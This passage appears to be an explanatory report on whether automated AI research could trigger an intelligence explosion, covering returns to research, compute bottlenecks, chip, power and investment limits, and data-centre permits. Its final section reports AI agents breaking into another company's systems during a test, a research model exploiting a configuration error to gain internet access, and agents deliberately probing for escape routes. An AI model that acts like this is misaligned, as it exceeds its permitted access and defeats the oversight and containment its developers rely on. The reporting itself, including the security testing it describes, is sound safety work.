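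Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate how capabilities respond to better algorithms from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute scores about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute would. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

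The estimate of the actual gain, about 9 per cent per point, is cruder. It starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

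Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff estimated it themselves, and the calculation combines a survey about one model with the score of another. Speeding up people's work also raises total research output by less, because research depends on other inputs too. However, the 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

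The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. With that figure and all else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. If the return were instead 0.83, as estimated for chess, the threshold would rise to about 19 per cent. The threshold would also rise if research effort has more than tripled lately. This is likely, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another, which can give badly wrong results. For chess, this method gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83.

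In a METR research note about the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Comparing 9 with 15 per cent therefore gives some reason to think the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it can't show how far away the threshold is or when AI research might cross it.

### Accelerations that stop

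AI progress could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help with some parts of building a model much more than others. Amdahl's law applies to algorithms too. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total by almost half. Even a perfect version would then save only about 1 per cent of the remaining compute, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other process.

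A spurt also ends when the part that AI improves nears its limit. For example, if a kernel, the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip, is 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

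METR found some evidence of this pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to human work diminished much more slowly, with each 1 per cent speed-up costing roughly $2,500 in labour. A company that measured only the agents' early gains would have overestimated what further spending could achieve. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, though, and newer models may do better.

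Full automation could produce a much larger temporary acceleration, even with r below 1, because r describes how the pace changes as software improves, not the jump when millions of automated researchers join a staff of thousands. Under the chess estimates, where λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, a 1,000-fold increase in research labour would immediately raise the pace by a factor of 1,000^0.39, or about 15. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 6 per cent longer than the last, so the pace wouldn't fall by half until efficiency had doubled 12 times. Those doublings would take about five months, compared with four and a half years at today's pace. Chan and colleagues still would not count this as an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because they require the acceleration to be self-sustaining.

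The example is generous because it assumes that a thousand times more labour is useful without more compute for experiments, and because it applies a value of λ from a project whose research effort grew by 23 per cent a year. If the shortage of experiments reduced the effective increase in labour to tenfold, the pace would rise only 2.5-fold and the same 12 doublings would take about two and a half years. For a forecaster, the size of that first jump can matter as much as whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill similarly describe r as mainly a guide to the long run.

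### Whether AI progress has sped up

At least one measure of AI capabilities, METR's time horizon, has accelerated. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three since 2024. The faster trend began before AI could have done much of the research, since coding agents were not in wide use in 2024, and even in early 2025 studies disagreed about whether AI helped programmers at all. Ho and Whitfill suggest another cause for faster algorithmic progress, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

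METR's investigation at Anthropic is more relevant because it covers a period when AI was already doing much more of the work. It found that the company's models have been improving faster than they did before October 2025. But faster progress alone doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because outside inputs were growing too. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Either could account for some of the improvement.

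Algorithmic efficiency would be a better test, since it separates better methods from more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe its historical growth as smooth and steady. However, calculating it requires knowing how much compute companies used to train their models, which has been uncertain since 2024. The measurements are therefore weakest for the period when AI began to contribute seriously to the research. Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, not on a separate measurement.

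Forecasters gave a large acceleration a modest chance before most of the 2026 evidence appeared. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave it an 8 per cent chance.

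## Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will improve an AI system, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Each training run occupies chips for hours, days or weeks. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would have far more ideas to test but the same number of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding the final training runs of its released models. Divided among a million researchers, that is $4,500 each, enough to rent about a quarter of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, for the year at $2 an hour. GPT-4.5's final training run used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing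 the AI Chip Users explorer*. Even if all of that went to experiments and none to customers, a million researchers would have about three H100s each.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The other 90 per cent went to test runs, basic research, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that OpenAI never released. The total is based on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because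 outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. The investor figures included projections for the last months of the year, so the 10 per cent share is approximate.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the accounts that both companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12 per cent if that model's family were excluded.

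Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. But the elasticity describes only the effect of small changes from the present mix of people and chips. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips didn't, the result would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

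### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They use the standard equation for research progress, but research effort now comes from a CES combination of labour and research compute, in which γ is the weight on compute. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates without limit under these conditions:

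| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, which means r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, which means ideas get easier to find |

Suppose σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power, is 1, and γ, the weight of computing power in research effort, is two-thirds. An intelligence explosion would then require r, the returns to research effort, to exceed 3 rather than 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of r by three. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however much AI labor is added. An explosion would then require software advances to make further advances so much easier that progress accelerated even with constant research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant human workforce could then have set off an explosion without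 AI.

To estimate σ, they examine how companies responded to prices. A company that minimises its costs will choose its inputs so that

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute.

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental rate, per unit of calculation, of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu had no direct source for research compute, so they took each company's training compute from Epoch AI's database and divided it by three,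 because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose even faster than that relative price fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. If that is right, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and limited compute would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

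The answer reverses if experiments must grow with the largest models. An algorithm that worked well for GPT-2 might be a poor choice for GPT-4, so a company may need to test ideas at close to the size of its best model. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

N = x · (research compute / training compute)

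The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The reversal occurs because the price trend depends on how compute is measured. A unit of computation has become far cheaper, but the largest training runs have grown so much that the cost of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies bought much more raw compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. When compute is counted in near-frontier experiments, however, the same spending took a growing share of their money while the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without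 it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

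They describe the results as similar throughout, but one change to the price of compute lowers the first estimate of σ from well above 1 to 0.89. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, a fixed stock of chips would cap research effort, but only at about 325 times its starting level.

The near-frontier estimates are weaker than their consistency suggests. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate depends only on whether headcount changed with relative wages at a given level of training compute, and not on how many experiments anyone ran.

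Any constant ratio would give the same two estimates, so it doesn't matter that Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a ratio of about nine rather than a third. A change in the ratio would affect the estimates, though, and one seems to have occurred just after the data end. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

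The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression reduced σ from 2.58 to about zero. If that version were correct, σ should not have changed. Companies may also have bought more compute because larger models worked better, not because chips were cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Forecasters can't use them to say whether limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

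### How large an experiment has to be

The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments stay informative as models grow. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that a company can run more experiments on the same number of chips as its algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many models of a given ability. Labour, experiments and therefore research effort all grow in proportion to A, the quality of the software. The threshold for acceleration then returns to r = 1, whatever the value of σ.

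Better algorithms don't let the company run more experiments if those experiments have to stay near the frontier, because they improve the test model and the largest model equally. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against the claim that progress strictly depends on near-frontier experiments, although growth in the number of researchers and the total amount of compute may have made up for the scarcity.

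Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. They cite two studies of scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and compute. In one of those studies, published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data equally. The earlier extrapolation was wrong partly because Kaplan's team had used small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that, at the scale of 2023's models, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for developers who had followed the earlier advice.

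Better extrapolation could still help a great deal. If researchers learned to rely on runs a thousandth of the full size instead of a hundredth, they could run ten times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a one-off rise in x like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion; only a continuing rise would. But a tenfold gain would matter for a forecast of the next few years.

Automated researchers could also get more from each chip by designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising runs early. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Reducing that waste would let the same chips run more experiments, but the gains would stop once the chips were fully busy.

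Davidson uses such possibilities to argue that estimates from other industries exaggerate the problem. Those estimates imply that unlimited labour with fixed capital would raise output by a factor of 2 to 100. For US manufacturing, with a σ of 0.7, the limit is about 6. He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible for AI research, and he points out that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

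Davidson's own range for σ is about 0.83 to 1, which puts the limit at 32-fold or higher. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The choice of σ within this range matters fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Davidson describes the post as "thrown together quickly", and he based the range on his judgement and conversations with researchers.

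A reader commenting on the post objected that every such limit, high or low, is calculated by assuming that labour and compute are in balance today. If one slow person did all AI research, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could go only a few times faster than that person. The true limit is higher than the formula implies if AI companies are now short of good researchers relative to chips, and lower if they are already short of chips.

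### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms save little compute in a small model but a great deal in a large one. A widely used estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this increase by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most single improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold.

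They then trained two kinds of model at a range of sizes, the Transformer and the older design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If these trends hold up to the scale of 2023's models, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early Transformer. Multiplying by 3.7 for the corrected balance of model size and data, and by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total efficiency gain of roughly 3,400-fold. The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, the gain over the same years might be about 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law would deliver in a decade.

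Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their trends from around 10¹⁶ operations to 10²², and the largest Transformer in their experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total considerably, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also includes no experiments on training data and stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The direct measurements are more reliable than the extrapolation, and they show the Transformer's advantage growing almost fourfold between two levels of performance.

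This weakens the case for a high r, which relies heavily on the claim that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. The reconstructed gain is 2.1-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate of 1.5-fold for small models. If research effort tripled annually, as they assume, these rates would imply an r of about 0.68 or 0.37 instead of 1. Davidson's point that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer is also weaker, since growing training runs may have produced much of that progress.

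Steady progress in the past could therefore hide a limit. Analysts usually treat capabilities C as the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, so that doubling either one doubles C. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller of A and T is still 100. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If T then doubled to 200, C would quadruple to 40,000, because the company could make more use of algorithms it already had. Nobody would notice this limit as long as T rose every year, but an intelligence explosion that relied on software alone would run into it.

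Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were planning to build large models. They had little reason to look for algorithms suited to amounts of compute they didn't expect to have, and no way to test them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look instead for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories do now. The formula would then reflect which algorithms researchers chose to look for rather than which ones exist. There is little evidence either way, because the leading companies have never had to work for long with fixed compute.

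Some improvements to AI need no large training run. Davidson mentions scaffolding, which is the software and tools built around a finished model, and data that models produce as they work. He argues that AI progress could accelerate if just one such route worked, so a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to prevent it. But that route would also need enough room for improvement to sustain the acceleration. And a company that tested ideas only on small models could miss the most valuable ones because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an algorithm might make small models worse and large ones better.

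### An experiment with randomised budgets

The effects of people and chips are hard to separate in past data because companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets at random and measuring how much they innovate. If those with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think. If they fell far behind, adding automated researchers would probably achieve little without more chips. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they did, companies could keep using small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version would be more accurate.

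Varying both the number of researchers and their compute would allow a direct estimate of σ, but the differences would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and compute doesn't, assuming the two have equal weight.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

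Doubling the labour would barely distinguish a σ of 0.5 from one of 2.58, although only the lower value implies a cap on research effort. Few companies could give randomly chosen teams ten times the usual staff, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour, which would make a tenfold increase affordable. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though the answers would have to be improbably precise to reveal σ.

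In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies. A trial lasting a few months might underestimate σ, because teams need time to adapt to plentiful labour and scarce chips. Only a company able to pay for a frontier training run could check whether the results hold at that scale.

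## Limits on adding computing power: chips, electricity, money and permission

A company that is short of chips for experiments can buy more, and AI companies have been buying them quickly. How long this can continue depends on chip factories, power supplies, investors and governments.

### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

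These figures cover new chips. The total stock has grown faster, and has passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported that the stock was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The stock has grown faster than the additions because the 2023 surge started from a small base. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to the same rate.

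Compute for the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Training runs can outgrow the stock of chips only by lasting longer or using a larger share of it. At the time of the report, a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed capacity. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, that share rises 1.8-fold a year, reaching 25 per cent after about four years and 100 per cent after a little over six. Growth in training compute would have to slow well before then, because several companies need chips at the same time and also use them to serve customers.

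### Chips and memory

Each increase in scale brings in slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI set out the lead times in a 2025 essay:

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
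| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new cutting-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Chip production is still rising quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made between 1 and 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

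The number of TPUs rose by about 65 per cent, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase in computing power. Further growth depends on factory capacity as well as better designs. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because the equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers must then install and tune it. Much of the chip output of 2028 will therefore depend on equipment that manufacturers order in 2026.

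AI servers also need large amounts of memory, which is getting more expensive. Microsoft expects its capital spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher memory and storage costs, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). At higher prices, the same budget buys less computing power, so growth in spending can overstate growth in computing power.

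### Electricity

The chips in the January estimate need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *AI in 2030* projects that AI's energy use will grow about 1.6-fold a year, more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. At that rate, starting from 10 gigawatts, AI would use about 65 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2030.

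The world could generate that much power, but data centres need it in particular places. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, while a data centre can take much less time. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days.

By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, to the grid run by ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand of a little over 90. Much of this demand is speculative, and some developers file duplicate requests. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier alone would still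 add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the record peak.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, found that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power supply and a customer. Chevron, for example, is building a power plant for Microsoft without a grid connection. Generating their own power shortens developers' wait for the grid, but they then have to obtain generators, fuel and air permits.

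### Money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, up from the $640 billion or more planned in January.

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year since then. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.6, close to Epoch AI's figure for growth in new capacity. By this rough calculation, larger budgets account for more than half of the growth. If budgets stopped rising, new capacity would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

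Most of these companies already cannot cover their budgets with their own cash. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which is the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

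Borrowing can cover the gap for a while. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

The four companies' 2026 spending equals about 2.4 per cent of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. If their spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would pass 10 per cent of today's output in 2029. These comparisons are rough because some of the money goes abroad or to projects such as warehouses. Economic growth wouldn't change the result much, since even Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario has growth of only about 6 per cent a year by 2030.

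*AI in 2030* projects that the chips and data centres for the biggest model of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, less than Amazon alone is spending in 2026. Money is therefore more likely to limit the growth of total compute, including compute for experiments and for running automated researchers, than to prevent one very large training run.

### Why larger projects could slow growth

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that growth in compute will slow even if investors remain interested. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are likely to pay for a smaller increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. As projects get larger, each takes longer to produce results, so investors wait longer between decisions.

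The essay estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which would move the date to about 2035.

The delay reaches five years because each round of investment waits for the one before, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. Suppose each round multiplies the company's compute by 2.2, which is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and the first round takes a year. Each later round then takes about four months longer than the last, so the first five take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds, or about nine years, which puts it in late 2034. By the fifth round,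 growth has slowed from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.4-fold.

The date depends heavily on the added lead time. At the end of the essay, Epoch AI refers to eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, which gives mid-2033 in the same calculation. It says that four months is also plausible, which gives early 2032. Epoch AI also says that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses.

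Spending has not yet slowed as the essay predicted. In mid-2025, OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute. Growth of 2.2-fold would have raised that rate to about $29 billion by mid-2026, but its commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion. The large cloud companies have also raised their spending plans before seeing the full returns on earlier spending. Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, according to UDN, and SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua.

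Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had predicted, because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity to it. Microsoft expects some of that capacity in the first half of 2027. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

This evidence counts against the idea that investors wait for proof before each increase, but it doesn't yet cover the longest lead times, because OpenAI's spending is in the range where Epoch AI expects projects to take two or three years. The four- or five-year wait for new chip factories would apply at spending of around $300 billion.

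### From better models to more compute

Better AI models attract more revenue, which companies spend on more compute to build even better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could relieve shortages of chips and data. Halving the extra revenue from a given improvement in models would halve the strength of the loop.

A late model can also delay the computing power for later ones, because it holds back the revenue that pays for chips. According to *AI in 2030*, revenue at leading AI companies grows about threefold a year. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and a better model arrives six months late while revenue stays flat. After those six months, the company's revenue is 42 per cent lower than it would have been, and so is its next order for chips. If the order takes two years to turn into working capacity, the company will be short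 of compute long after it has released the late model. Once revenue growth returns to its old rate, however, the company's delay stays at six months.

Investors can prevent even that shortage by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But companies that depend on outside money are vulnerable if investors lose confidence. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent after its October results, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. A loss of confidence could lengthen a six-month delay, because lenders might reduce funding for the whole industry and not only for the company whose model is late.

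A shortage of compute can also hold back revenue. Microsoft can't sell computing capacity it doesn't yet have, and an AI company with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research. A finished model also earns nothing from customers if the company decides not to release it, as happened when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns.

### Permission to build data centres

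Opposition to data centres grew among both Republicans and Democrats in Texas throughout 2026, over strain on the grid, pollution from gas generators and water use. In Virginia, the board of Loudoun County, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

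Texas paused approvals for data centres twice. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large power users and its approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

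The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November after an eight-week halt, although ERCOT had not finished its audit. By 28 November, the grid pause had lasted almost four months and National Law Review had found no public sign that it had ended, though some headlines had described the return of permits as the end of the freeze. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December, and regulators were due to discuss them a week later.

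The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, could extend the restrictions when she takes office in January 2027. She defeated Abbott in the November election after promising to keep data-centre approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Even a long pause in one state would probably slow growth less worldwide than locally, since developers can build elsewhere. The effect would be larger if other states with cheap power and land adopted similar rules, or if the rules also covered sites with their own generators.

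### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

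Other research continued, but many training and testing jobs involving OpenAI's Astra model stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems. The new monitoring requires ongoing extra compute, equal to about 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors.

OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the company's research systems and found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming.

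On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. Amodei attributed the delay of at least six weeks to higher standards for security and alignment (making models behave as intended), not to an incident. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security work falls short, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

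Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates, and that the company released new models during the autumn. But Anthropic had already disclosed, in the prospectus for its share sale, a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes the delay more credible, though outsiders still can't tell how much research it held up.

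### Lost weeks and slower growth

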